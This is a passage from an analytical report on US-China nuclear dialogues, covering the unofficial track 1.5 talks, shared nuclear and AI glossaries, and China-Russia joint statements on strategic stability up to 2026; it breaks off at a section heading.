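At the Hawaii meeting of June 2011, the former American negotiator Linton Brooks presented practical proposals, one of which built on an idea that Hu Side had raised in Beijing seven months earlier. Brooks suggested that government experts from both countries spend several days jointly analyzing how well American missile defenses would work against Chinese missiles. They would also jointly assess North Korea's missiles, Washington's stated reason for the defenses. He also proposed that Washington notify Beijing before launching conventional prompt global strike weapons, which are non-nuclear weapons designed to hit distant targets quickly.

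In these years Chinese participants also gave presentations on the SM-3, an American interceptor carried on ships. They feared that advanced versions, stationed near the American coast, could stop the Chinese missiles that survived a first strike. According to Wheeler, most Americans had not understood this concern before, because the US Navy does not expect to keep such ships there routinely. But the two sides never carried out the joint analysis of missile defense. Lewis Dunn, who attended many of the meetings, regrets in his chapter for Roberts that they only gave parallel briefings.

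Participants at the February 2015 meeting in Beijing disagreed about, among other things, the lack of official talks. *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro 2015) reports that an American speaker listed offers China had declined and warned that Washington was losing patience. The Chinese answered that conditions were not ripe and that they did not know what official talks would cover. They ruled out any talks that would require China to reveal exact numbers of present and planned weapons. Some senior Chinese participants thought the unofficial meetings allowed a "richer" discussion anyway. One American conceded that Washington needed to prepare more in case Beijing agreed to official talks.

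The two sides also argued about parity. Americans worried that China might "sprint to parity" while the United States and Russia were reducing their arsenals. Some Chinese took this worry as evidence that Washington wanted to keep its nuclear superiority. The Americans explained that reducing to an equal level was very different from building up rapidly to one, but this did not satisfy the Chinese, who repeated that China was not seeking parity.

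The participants evidently found it easier to agree about North Korea's nuclear weapons than about their own. Both sides called a smaller group's discussion of North Korea their "best ever" on the subject. They agreed that the main dangers were the spread of North Korean nuclear technology and the safety and security of the weapons. The Chinese were also fairly open to working out joint "redlines" on further tests.

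### The end of American funding

China hosted no more meetings in the series after 2017. It postponed the 2018 round because Washington had imposed sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department and its head, according to Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general who contributed a chapter to Roberts. No missile force officers came to the last Hawaii meeting, in spring 2019. Yao adds that Chinese participants had trouble getting visas and that officials harassed several of them at American airports.

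The Defense Threat Reduction Agency decided in 2019 to withdraw its support. It gave the Chinese until March 2020 to reschedule the Beijing meeting, and ended the series when they did not. The Americans were frustrated that the Chinese delegations were becoming less senior and that each meeting produced fewer new insights. They also wanted leverage, having warned Beijing for years that they might drop the unofficial talks if it kept refusing official ones. Roberts writes that some in Washington thought the United States had to carry out the threat.

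### The official record

Official nuclear talks have been rare and short-lived. Roberts and Cossa and colleagues describe most of the attempts before 2023.

| Date | Official step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Presidents Clinton and Jiang Zemin agree to hold a high-level nuclear dialogue | China proves reluctant to begin |
| April 2006 | Presidents Bush and Hu Jintao agree to a nuclear dialogue | A single seminar, two years later |
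| April 2008 | The two defense ministries hold an experts' seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon | China postpones the next session over a US arms sale to Taiwan |
| 2010 | Washington invites Chinese views on its nuclear review and proposes a dialogue on strategic stability | China declines |
| November 2023 | Arms control officials meet in Washington | China suspends the talks in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan |

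In 2023 Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, met Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department. The Americans asked for more openness and practical steps to reduce nuclear risks. There was no second round. When China suspended the talks, its Foreign Ministry said Washington was entirely responsible.

Arms sales to Taiwan stopped official talks in both 2008 and 2024. The same sales provoked angry speeches at the unofficial meetings, but Santoro and Gromoll recall that those meetings usually went ahead without much delay until 2018. Beijing could suspend an official channel to show its displeasure, and lost little by keeping an unofficial one open. The dialogue that China, Russia and the United States announced in November 2026 will be official, so the next large arms sale may put it at risk.

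Unofficial contacts have continued on a smaller scale. Academics met in Beijing in autumn 2019, and a few virtual meetings followed during the pandemic. Track 2 talks resumed in Shanghai in March 2024. David Santoro of the Pacific Forum, who organized the American side, told Reuters that the Chinese participants were convinced China could win a conventional war over Taiwan without using nuclear weapons. Their view left open what China would do if it were losing. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences has also held dialogues on arms control with Chinese experts.

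### What the participants learned

Everyone who has reviewed the track 1.5 series agrees that it improved understanding. Some Americans complained that China had learned more than the United States, because the US side disclosed more. Santoro and Gromoll answer that most of what the Americans told China was already available in public documents, while the United States had no comparable way to learn about Chinese thinking.

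Wheeler, writing for a study of China's nuclear program ordered by Congress, is more cautious. He calls the talks' contribution to American knowledge of Chinese intentions "modest and slow" and warns that the Chinese could conceal whatever they chose. Chinese participants said they coordinated before meetings, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a disagreement within the delegation reflected a real debate in Beijing.

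The reviewers also remember some of the results differently. Yao writes that after several rounds the Americans stopped questioning whether China's no-first-use policy was genuine, though they still doubted that it would hold in extreme circumstances. Santoro and Gromoll recall the Americans saying that they gave the pledge little weight because nobody could verify it. Both accounts may be accurate, since the Americans could have thought the Chinese were sincere but still not wanted to rely on the pledge.

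Some of what the Americans learned soon went out of date. In 2008 they heard that China would put quality before quantity, but China has since greatly expanded its arsenal. In 2020, before researchers found the new silo fields, Roberts asked whether the old explanation still held. The Chinese participants may have honestly described the policy they knew, because secrecy kept many Chinese experts away from nuclear planning, as Tong Zhao has pointed out.

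Better understanding did not always reduce the danger either. The Americans once said they were concerned that China kept nuclear and conventional missiles at the same sites, where an attack on one kind might destroy the other. The Chinese found this concern useful and replied that it made them more confident in their decision to keep the missiles together.

### Whether positions changed

Chinese experts changed their views more than their government did. The experts at first dismissed strategic stability as a Cold War idea, but many later accepted the American concept as a basis for discussion. After Presidents Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands, California, in June 2013, many said they would advise Beijing to accept official talks. Roberts writes that the experts' advice was apparently unanimous and that the Communist Party rejected it. One Chinese participant told the Americans that Beijing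 "was not listening to us".

This supports the explanation based on domestic politics, which predicts that talks affect policy only when the participants can influence leaders. Unequal power also helps explain the refusal. Santoro and Gromoll think Beijing feared that, as the weaker nuclear power, it had too much to lose from official talks. But China was still far weaker in November 2023, when it agreed to meet shortly before a summit between Xi and President Joe Biden. The summit seems to explain the timing better than the balance of weapons does.

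Santoro and Gromoll saw growing Chinese interest in arms control. In 2016 participants said the Chinese military had been told to work out how far the United States and Russia would have to cut their forces before China could join negotiations. Some later suggested that Beijing might accept inspections under a specific treaty more readily than general openness. But Roberts, who attended most of the same meetings, heard arguments that had not changed since the 1990s.

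China's official conditions give more support to Roberts, and if anything they have become harder to meet. In 1982 Beijing said it would join talks once the superpowers had stopped testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons and had halved their arsenals. In 1988 it asked for further "drastic reductions" instead. In 1995 it also wanted them to abandon tactical nuclear weapons and missile defenses and to promise no first use. Its present formula, "when conditions are ripe", sets no numerical threshold. The American and Russian stockpiles have meanwhile fallen by much more than the half Beijing asked for in 1982.

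The American government did not change its position much either. Roberts concedes that US policy did not adapt to what the participants had learned. For instance, Washington kept giving Beijing the same assurances about missile defense after Chinese experts had explained why they did not find them credible. By the time Chinese participants became more receptive to the American idea of strategic stability, the first Trump administration was dropping the term.

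On some subjects the two sides moved further apart. In the early meetings, some Chinese participants admitted that American nuclear protection helped keep Japan and South Korea from building their own nuclear weapons. By 2015 a few were saying that this protection "molests" Chinese interests. China's disputes with Japan had worsened in the meantime, and continued talks did not offset their effect.

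### Whom the participants blame

| | Verdict on the talks | Who was mainly at fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santoro and Gromoll | Mixed success | Beijing | It refused official talks and kept its forces secret |
| Wheeler | Slow gains, worth continuing | Neither government in particular | Chinese secrecy, and poor follow-up between meetings |
| Yao Yunzhu | Successful and fruitful | Washington | Hostility, sanctions and visa problems under the first Trump administration |
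| Li Bin | Helpful | Mostly Washington, though both sides were suspicious | It attacked the dialogues and asked China to join arms talks without explaining how |

In his chapter for Roberts, Li complained about the American invitation in 2020 to join the New START negotiations, because the treaty's rules for counting weapons did not suit China's forces and American officials had not explained what would replace them. He also thought that the dialogues should aim at stability, with transparency only as a means to it. He proposed that the United States promise not to undermine China's ability to retaliate, and that China promise not to seek parity. Golden Dome and the Chinese build-up have since made both promises harder to believe.

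The talks were in trouble before the first Trump administration, which Yao blames for their decline. According to Roberts, the participants had compiled a long list of misperceptions by 2009 and found that leaders had little interest in correcting them. The American warnings in Beijing in February 2015 came almost two years before Trump took office. Yao's explanation fits the final break better, since the meetings took place fairly regularly until the sanctions and visa problems of 2018 and 2019. Roberts thought China's leaders preferred criticizing American nuclear policy to solving problems, but he also faulted Washington for training too few experts on China's nuclear forces.

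The verdicts also depend on what the talks were meant to achieve. Roberts recalls that the series began without clear objectives, and by that standard he considers it a success. Santoro and Gromoll say its main purpose for the United States was to lead to official talks, which it failed to do. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, later called the question of its real impact "unanswerable". He criticized both sides for explaining their positions without trying to solve problems, and thought reviving the talks would be "almost pointless" unless both governments treated official talks as the goal.

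Most of these reviewers had a stake in the series. Roberts, Santoro, Gromoll, Yao and Li all took part, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for Santoro and Gromoll's review. Wheeler's institute had helped organize the early meetings. None of them names a change in either country's nuclear forces or doctrine that resulted from the talks, though they had good reason to mention one.

Ending the talks did not work as pressure on Beijing. Official talks began more than three years later and lasted one meeting. In the interval, the two countries had no regular nuclear dialogue, official or unofficial, while China was building its silo fields. More meetings might not have given the Americans any warning, however, because many of the Chinese experts who attended were not involved in planning the build-up.

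## Whether shared vocabulary brings agreement

In the early rounds of the unofficial talks, American and Chinese experts often misunderstood each other because they used the same words to mean different things. Santoro recalls that they set the issues aside for a time and worked on definitions. If misunderstanding was a large part of the dispute, agreed definitions should have narrowed it. Since then, scientists from the two countries have written a nuclear glossary, the five recognized nuclear powers have written another, and AI experts have begun two of their own.

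### Words that do not match

The word "deterrence" caused the most trouble. Its Chinese translation, *weishe*, can also mean compelling, so Li Bin (in Li and Zhao) thinks that what Chinese scholars call "nuclear deterrence" is closest to what Americans call "nuclear coercion". Americans generally regard deterrence as legitimate, but many Chinese experts associated it with blackmail and refused to say in the talks that China was modernizing its forces to "strengthen deterrence" of the United States.

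In 1995 a Chinese white paper criticized "nuclear deterrence based on the first use of nuclear weapons". An American might have found this hypocritical, since China kept nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Li explains that Chinese critics of deterrence are really objecting to compellence. Chinese leaders have since become more comfortable with the word, *weishe*, which Xi used in his 2022 goal of a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system". The English word "deterrent" can make this goal sound purely defensive, but *weishe* leaves room for putting pressure on other countries.

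Several other terms cause similar problems.

| Chinese term | Usual English | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| *Weishe* (威慑) | Deterrence | Americans say they are strengthening deterrence, and Chinese listeners hear a plan to coerce China |
| *Junbei jingsai* (军备竞赛) | Arms race | China promises not to join an arms race, and Americans expect its arsenal to stay small |
| *Touming* (透明) | Transparency | Both governments endorse it, but Washington expects numbers and Beijing offers statements of intent |
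| *Youxian weishe* (有限威慑) | Limited deterrence | American specialists mean a force with options for limited nuclear war, but "limited" can also suggest a small, restrained force |
| *Anquan* (安全) | Security or safety | A proposal on nuclear *anquan* could concern attacks, accidents or both |

China's promise not to join an arms race covers only contests for global dominance. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025), the Shanghai scholars Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao warn that American military AI could set off an arms race, then recommend that China greatly strengthen its own AI warfare capabilities. Many Americans would call that joining the race, but the two scholars may be distinguishing a contest for dominance from other military buildups.

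The European Leadership Network's *Overcoming disunity* (2020), a study of meetings among the five nuclear powers, describes the dispute over transparency. It quotes the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States complained of China's lack of transparency about the scope and scale of its nuclear modernization. In the study's interviews, the Chinese side called its no-first-use policy "crystal clear". Both statements could be true, since the US complaint was about China's weapons and the Chinese side was describing its intentions for using them.

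"Limited" can be just as confusing. Xu Weidi, writing in Li and Zhao, describes China's approach under Mao and Deng as a "limited nuclear strategy" and praises its self-restraint. A reader who took this to mean limited deterrence in Johnston's sense would understand the opposite of what Xu means.

A better translation would not resolve all these differences. Li understands the American distinction between deterring and compelling, but thinks it breaks down in disputes that have lasted for decades, because nobody can say who first changed the status quo.

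### The scientists' glossary of 2008

A US National Academies committee and a group of Chinese scientists had been meeting since 1988, and in April 2006 they took up the idea of a joint glossary. The result was the National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*. The American team had five members, including the physicist Richard Garwin and Alastair Iain Johnston. The Chinese team had ten, including Hu Side and Sun Xiangli, several of whom worked at China's nuclear weapons institutes.

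The Chinese group drafted the first list of terms. The teams revised it by email and at joint meetings in September 2006 and March 2007, sent it to reviewers in both countries, and finalized the text in November 2007. The book came out in Beijing in April 2008, and the American side presented it on November 20, according to Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008).

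The glossary contains about 1,000 terms. For most of them, the teams agreed easily on a translation and printed the English and Chinese side by side. Where a term had one meaning in one language and several in the other, they wrote a common definition in both. Some terms meant different things even within one language, for example to soldiers and to diplomats. For these, the teams often agreed on a single translation but listed the different interpretations. In the preface, the teams wrote that where the two sides could not agree on a term, they wanted each to at least understand how the other used it.

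The teams took definitions from existing sources where they could, preferring international documents, then government ones. This worked well for technical terms, which make up most of the book. The index lists only about 50 terms under nuclear strategy, including "limited deterrence", "nuclear blackmail", and separate entries for "compellence" and "deterrence". "Strategic stability", "crisis stability" and "arms race stability" appear under international security. But an entry in the index guarantees only a translation, not a common definition, and neither government was bound to use the terms as the scientists did.

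### The glossary of the five nuclear powers

The National Academies credit the scientists' work with leading to an official glossary by the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. If they are right, this is one of the few cases in which unofficial US–China nuclear work led to an official document. The five governments agreed on the project in London in 2009, and China coordinated the work from 2012. The governments published the first edition in 2015.

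That edition disappointed some countries without nuclear weapons. According to the European Leadership Network, it borrowed many definitions from existing glossaries, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's, and lacked disarmament vocabulary. One critic called the project "adding insult to injury" because the nuclear powers were also questioning their earlier disarmament commitments. Officials from the five countries replied that using old definitions reaffirmed earlier work, and that the idea came from American and Soviet treaty negotiations.

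American and Soviet negotiators needed definitions because their obligations depended on them. A limit on missile launchers means little until both sides agree on what counts as a launcher. The five powers were not negotiating any such limit, so no limit depended on their definitions.

Experts from the five countries met four more times in 2019 and 2020, including three times in Beijing. China wanted a long document to show progress, while some officials from the other countries doubted that they could finish one in time. The second edition, the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), is apparently a supplement to the first, since it has 60 "new terms" according to its English foreword and 60 entries in total according to its Chinese foreword.

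The glossary's section on strategic policy has only three entries: not aiming missiles at any country in peacetime, the policies that governments announce about their nuclear forces, and promises to help a non-nuclear country attacked with nuclear weapons. The section does not define deterrence or strategic stability. Other entries cover subjects such as detonators, mobile launchers and taking warheads apart. A new chapter on verification could be useful if the five nuclear-weapon states ever negotiate limits.

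According to the foreword, the glossary has no legal status and does not commit any country politically to any position. The five governments nonetheless submitted it to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a step toward greater transparency. China could therefore lead a transparency project without revealing how many warheads it had.

### Why "strategic stability" resisted definition

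Santoro wrote in 2022 that experts used "strategic stability" widely but that no official document had ever defined it, even in the United States. This is a slight exaggeration, because the US–Soviet statement of 1990 came close to a definition by listing what would make the relationship more stable, but Washington and Beijing had no equivalent statement.

Sharing the term "strategic stability" did not bring agreement, partly because Americans generally used it in the narrow sense, while many Chinese experts took the holistic view. Translators could not fix this, because the Chinese phrase 战略稳定 matches the English one word for word.

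A definition could also have carried political risks. If Washington had signed the narrow one, Beijing could have cited it against American missile defenses, while the broad one would have let Beijing call arms sales to Taiwan a breach of strategic stability. Beijing had reasons for caution too, since the narrow definition would have prompted questions about its silos. Both governments could use the term without taking these risks as long as it stayed undefined.

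American experts have since defined strategic stability unofficially, in an addition to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), as an impermanent condition in which "neither actor has a rational incentive to initiate the use of military force". Unlike the usual American definition, this one covers conventional as well as nuclear force and leaves out arms races. Under it, a large build-up would be destabilizing only if it gave one side a reason to attack. Americans therefore do not always define the term the same way.

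### What clearer words changed

Santoro thinks the work on definitions improved the unofficial talks considerably. The experts moved on to more substantive discussions, and more senior people began to attend. But this took several years, and the participants might have made some of the same progress by getting to know each other. They also still disagreed about what some key terms meant.

Officials from the five nuclear powers similarly said that their talks on nuclear doctrine, which ran alongside the work on the glossary, were of "immense value" for clearing up misunderstandings. According to the European Leadership Network, they declined to give examples when pressed in London in February 2020, probably to avoid embarrassing one another.

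The United States and China understand each other fairly well on missile defense, but they have never agreed on how much American defense China should tolerate. Ding and Jiang judge American military AI by the usual American criteria, crisis stability and arms-race stability, and conclude that it harms both. An American official could understand this argument and still reject it.

As the unequal-power explanation predicted, experts agreed on definitions without any effect on forces or limits. The strategic culture explanation correctly predicted that words such as "deterrence" would cause difficulty and that talks would become easier once the experts had worked through them. But if different concepts were the main cause of the dispute, the two governments should have moved closer as their experts came to understand each other, and they have not.

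### Parallel glossaries for AI

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026 (Tsinghua CISS, 2026). The participants soon found that they could not understand each other's views precisely without common definitions (Brookings, 2025, event transcript).

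Unlike the nuclear scientists, they have each side define the terms for itself and publish its definitions separately. There is no common text, although China Daily called the result a "shared glossary". The newspaper quoted Dong Ting, one of the Chinese participants, as saying that the aim was partly to understand why the two sides define terms differently.

Both sides published their first definitions in August 2024. The Chinese definitions appeared in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), whose contributors included Xu Weidi and two specialists from China's National University of Defense Technology. In Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 more terms about AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

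The most important differences concern four terms.

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it | Either "acceptable" or "unacceptable", depending on features such as whether humans can stop it |
| Meaningful human control | Informed human decisions, enough information to judge legality, and tested weapons with trained operators | Human confirmation at critical points, such as before a strike |
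| Transparency | How much information people have about an AI system | Humans can understand how the system works, but openness must not harm national interests |
| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee the system | The system does not follow human goals, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

The difference over autonomous weapons could matter a great deal in a treaty. In a paper submitted to UN talks in 2022, China listed five features of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, needs no human involvement during its whole mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that humans cannot predict. A drone that chose its own targets but obeyed an order to stop would be an autonomous weapon by the American definition but would not have all five Chinese features. If a weapon needs all five to be unacceptable, a ban would cover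 very few weapons that an army would want, since few commanders would want one they could not stop.

"Meaningful human control" caused a different problem because, the Chinese experts wrote, scholars had developed the term and it was not an official military one. The American definition also comes from scholars, and the Pentagon's directive instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Chinese condition on transparency resembles Beijing's position on nuclear weapons, which is to accept openness only as far as its security allows.

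The Chinese experts had no established definition of "loss of control" in AI, so in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the legal scholar Li Qiang built one from general Chinese usage and a Chinese AI safety framework. His entry also covers extremists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Americans would usually call that misuse, because the AI system may be doing what its user wants. If the two governments agreed to warn each other about losses of control, such a case might require a warning under the Chinese definition but not under the American one.

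Li Qiang also suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to help organize, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, while the stricter test, "effective control", requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. The choice of test would matter for AI agents because they pursue goals by taking many steps that nobody specifically ordered. Under the stricter test, an agent could be outside effective control even while doing its job properly.

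## What China signs with Russia on strategic stability

China has had an agreed definition of strategic stability with Russia since 2016, but it has none with the United States. Presidents Xi and Putin have issued three joint statements on the subject, in June 2016, June 2019 and May 2025. They also included passages on it in broader statements in February 2022 and May 2026. Xinhua's list of documents from the 2026 summit includes no separate statement on strategic stability.

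| | Meaning given to stability | American actions criticized | Promises between China and Russia | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | A condition of international relations, with political and military requirements | Missile defenses in Europe and South Korea; prompt global strike | None beyond an offer of dialogue | The broad definition |
| June 2019 | Repeats support for the 2016 principles | Leaving arms treaties; missile defense, including in space; preparing to resume nuclear tests | To coordinate on missile treaties and study new technologies together | Names the United States; asks for all nuclear weapons abroad to go home |
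| February 2022 | No definition | Missile defense; new missiles for Asia and Europe; AUKUS, the defense partnership with Britain and Australia | To keep coordinating | China opposes NATO enlargement |
| May 2025 | No formal definition, but calls the link between offensive and defensive weapons central | Golden Dome; missiles near Russian and Chinese borders; nuclear protection of allies; AUKUS | To "jointly address" common threats | A detailed argument about first strikes; a line on military AI |
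| May 2026 | Says the 2025 positions still hold | Golden Dome; missiles abroad; letting New START's limits lapse | To respond together to missile deployments | Russia "respects" China's position on three-way arms talks |

### The definition of 2016

In the June 2016 statement, Xi and Putin complained that other countries usually treat strategic stability as a purely military idea about nuclear weapons. They proposed treating it as a condition of international relations in general. Politically, they said, all countries should follow the UN Charter's rules on the use of force, respect other countries' legitimate interests in regional crises, and stay out of their domestic politics. Militarily, countries should keep their forces at the lowest level their security requires and avoid building up weapons or enlarging alliances in ways that might force others to respond.

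An analyst using the narrow definition of strategic stability would ask whether a weapon makes a first strike more tempting. The 2016 definition is broader, so a government could also harm strategic stability by admitting a new member to an alliance or supporting another country's opposition, even if it moved no nuclear weapons.

Xi and Putin's definition is close to that of the Chinese holistic school, which also treats nuclear weapons as one factor among many. But the holistic school focuses mainly on the whole relationship between particular countries, including trade and trust, while Xi and Putin set out rules for everyone. Their definition is nearer to the broadest of Edward Warner's three uses, an order in which states live in harmony. In *中ロ「戦略的安定に関する共同声明」について*, a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Yamaguchi (2025) sees similarities between China's political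 approach and the Soviet Union's. Russia therefore did not have to adopt a foreign idea to sign.

The rules are also loose enough that both governments can claim to follow them. Russia has about seven times as many usable warheads as China, and each can say that its arsenal is no larger than its security requires. Russia endorsed the UN Charter's rules on force in this statement two years after annexing Crimea, and it invaded Ukraine in 2022. China has not condemned the invasion. China's 350 new silos are a build-up that another country might feel forced to answer.

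### From political rules to first strikes

The 2016 statement criticized "certain countries" without naming them. Three years later Xi and Putin named the United States, in a statement that their diplomats sent to the United Nations (Ma and Polyanskiy (2019), in *Letter dated 7 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative of China*). They accused Washington of undermining stability by abandoning the ABM Treaty and deciding to leave the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. China defended the INF Treaty even though it had never joined and its own DF-26 regional missiles would have been illegal under it.

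The February 2022 joint statement, available in English as the USC US-China Institute's *Russia-China Joint Statement on International Relations, February 4, 2022* (2022), is best known for declaring a friendship with "no limits". Xi and Putin issued it 20 days before Russia invaded Ukraine. In it, China joined Russia in opposing NATO enlargement, and Russia joined China in criticizing AUKUS. They had similarly backed each other in 2016, when they jointly condemned an American missile defense system in Europe, which mainly concerned Russia, and THAAD in South Korea, which mainly concerned China.

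By May 2025, China and Russia's argument had become much more technical. The *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) describes the attack that Chinese specialists fear, in which accurate missiles, some based close to their targets, strike first and defenses then stop the retaliation. The two governments object to Golden Dome on these grounds and call the link between offensive and defensive weapons a central principle of strategic stability.

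This reasoning justified the ABM Treaty and would have been familiar to American negotiators in the 1970s. The 2025 statement is therefore closer to the narrow American definition of stability than the 2016 statement was.

But the two governments still take the broad view. They say that preventing conflicts matters more than trying to "manage" them, and that measures to reduce nuclear risks cannot last while some participants encroach on the "core interests" of others. China's suspension of official nuclear talks in July 2024 was consistent with this principle.

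On May 20, 2026, five days after his summit with Trump ended, Xi signed another statement with Putin. According to the English translation in Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*, Xi and Putin said that Golden Dome was doing significant damage to strategic stability. Xi had just adopted the phrase "strategic stability" with Trump to describe US–China relations. Xi and Putin also made a new complaint, accusing Japan of stockpiling sensitive nuclear material that has no credible civilian use.

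### What China left out

The 2025 statement omits three positions from the 2019 statement. In 2019, China and Russia said that nuclear powers should reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their security policies, called for the return of all nuclear weapons stationed abroad, and promised to work for the early entry into force of the nuclear test ban treaty.

Russia's policy had changed on all three points in the meantime. In March 2023 Xi and Putin repeated that nuclear powers should not station nuclear weapons abroad, and four days later Putin announced that Russia would station some in Belarus. In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban. A year later it revised its nuclear doctrine, which now allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

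China still takes these positions when it writes alone. In its white paper of November 2025, published six months after the joint statement, it asks nuclear powers to bring home weapons deployed abroad and give up deterrence based on first use. None of the three joint statements on stability mentions the no-first-use pledge at the center of China's declared policy. Beijing most likely leaves out what would embarrass Moscow, although the published texts do not show who asked for the omissions.

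### No limits on either arsenal

None of the joint statements sets a number for either country's weapons. Although Russia's arsenal is much larger than China's, China has not publicly asked Russia for anything more specific than the deep cuts it demands of both Russia and the United States.

China has also refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on nuclear limits. The first Trump administration invited it in 2020. Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, explained the refusal by saying that China would gladly join if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen.

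New START lapsed in February 2026 after Trump did not respond to Moscow's proposal to extend its limits by a year, according to Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues*. In the statement China and Russia issued that May, China says it appreciates Russia's proposal that Russia and the United States keep to the treaty's main limits. Russia says it respects China's position on three-way negotiations, thus agreeing not to press for limits on China.

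China could have accepted New START's limits without giving up a single weapon, so their size does not explain its refusal to join. The treaty allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 long-range launchers and bombers. China has 620 warheads in all and, Kristensen and colleagues estimate, about 567 intercontinental launchers, submarine missile tubes and nuclear bombers. It could have more than doubled its warheads and stayed within the limits. But the treaty also required inspections and regular exchanges of data, which would have revealed how many of China's silos were loaded. Joining would also have meant dropping its demand that the countries with the largest arsenals make cuts first.

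China and Russia's binding promises to each other are in older agreements. They exchanged no-first-use pledges in 1994 and repeated them in their 2001 friendship treaty, along with a promise not to aim strategic nuclear missiles at each other. The treaty also forbids force, threats and economic pressure between them, as their prime ministers recalled in an October 2026 communiqué published by Xinhua. Xi and Putin extended the treaty in May 2026. It is not an alliance, and Sinocism's *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2026), a bilingual text of part of the May statement, describes the relationship as one of "non-alliance". Neither country can verify the other's nuclear promises, and either could re-aim its missiles quickly.

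### Notice of missile launches

One agreement between China and Russia does regulate military activity. In October 2009 they agreed to notify each other before launching ballistic missiles or space rockets. The agreement was for ten years, and in December 2020 their defense ministers extended it for another ten.

Radars and satellites can detect a launch but not its purpose or the missile's payload. Officers who know the date and direction of a planned test can match it to what they see, which makes a false alarm less likely. This matters more if either country is prepared to launch on warning. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1988. China had no such agreement with the United States when it tested a submarine-launched missile in July 2026.

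Under the 2009 agreement, China gives regular notice of missile launches to Russia, whose arsenal is far larger than its own, but it gives no such notice to the United States. This is a problem for the explanation based on unequal power. Political trust is the obvious reason, although geography may also matter, because missiles could cross the long China–Russia border within minutes. The agreement is a practical measure for crisis stability, but it did not result from the shared definition, which came seven years later.

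In October 2019 Putin said that Russia was also helping China build an early-warning system to detect missile attacks. Such help would do more for China's ability to retaliate than any of the joint statements.

### Shared doctrine or shared complaint

China and Russia agree on some points of doctrine. Since 2016 they have consistently objected to missile defense combined with long-range precision weapons, and by 2025 they could explain step by step how the combination might make a first strike more attractive. By this report's test for convergence, they share the term "strategic stability" and at least one criterion for judging weapons.

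But Russia and China apply that criterion only to the United States and its allies. Both have accurate missiles that could strike command posts and are developing missile defenses, yet they do not ask whether their own weapons meet the criterion. They also have not used it to set limits on each other.

Chinese accounts of the statements also emphasize China's image and its opposition to Washington. In an essay published by Peking University's iGCU, a research institute, the scholar Ji Zhiye presents the 2016 and 2019 statements as a response to American unilateralism. In the official article *Working Together to Maintain Global Strategic Stability and Promote World Peace*, Zhang Jun, then an assistant foreign minister, presents the 2019 statement as a sign of trust between China and Russia and of their responsibility as major powers.

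Their cooperation has clear limits outside nuclear policy too. Chatham House's *China and Russia’s strategic duo endures* (2026) argues that their alignment has not removed mistrust and that Beijing is reluctant to depend on Russian energy. At the May 2026 summit they apparently made no progress on a gas pipeline that Moscow badly wanted, according to OSW, a research center in Warsaw.

A shared complaint against Washington explains the statements better than a shared doctrine does. Each country endorses the other's grievances, and Chinese positions that Russia no longer follows have disappeared from the text. Those omissions would be harder to reconcile with a shared doctrine, since no first use and a smaller role for nuclear weapons are central to China's stated beliefs.

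If China and Russia agreed more deeply on doctrine, that would support the strategic culture explanation of the US–China divergence, because they would share a concept that Americans lack. The broad 2016 definition gives that explanation some support. But the most precise idea they share, the link between offensive and defensive weapons, came from American and Soviet arms control, and China adopted it without difficulty.

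The complaint China shares with Russia mainly supports the explanation based on China's politics and its leaders' view of the United States. The explanation based on unequal power correctly predicted that China would sign promises and criticism but no limits. However, it only partly explains the criticism, because Russia makes the same objections even though it has more usable warheads than the United States. Both countries may fear American technology more than the size of the American arsenal.

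The political explanation also has a weakness, because it implies that China would agree to more with Russia as relations improved. The two governments now call their relationship the best in its history, and their joint criticism of Washington has become longer and more detailed. Yet their nuclear promises date from 1994, 2001 and 2009, and they have since extended those agreements without adding any limit on their weapons.

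## What the two governments meant by strategic stability in 2026

Xi and Trump adopted the phrase "strategic stability" in May 2026, after Xi had issued three joint statements on the subject with Putin. Washington and Beijing published separate accounts of the May summit in Beijing and of Xi's state visit to Washington in September, and these accounts have little in common beyond the phrase.

### The texts of May and September

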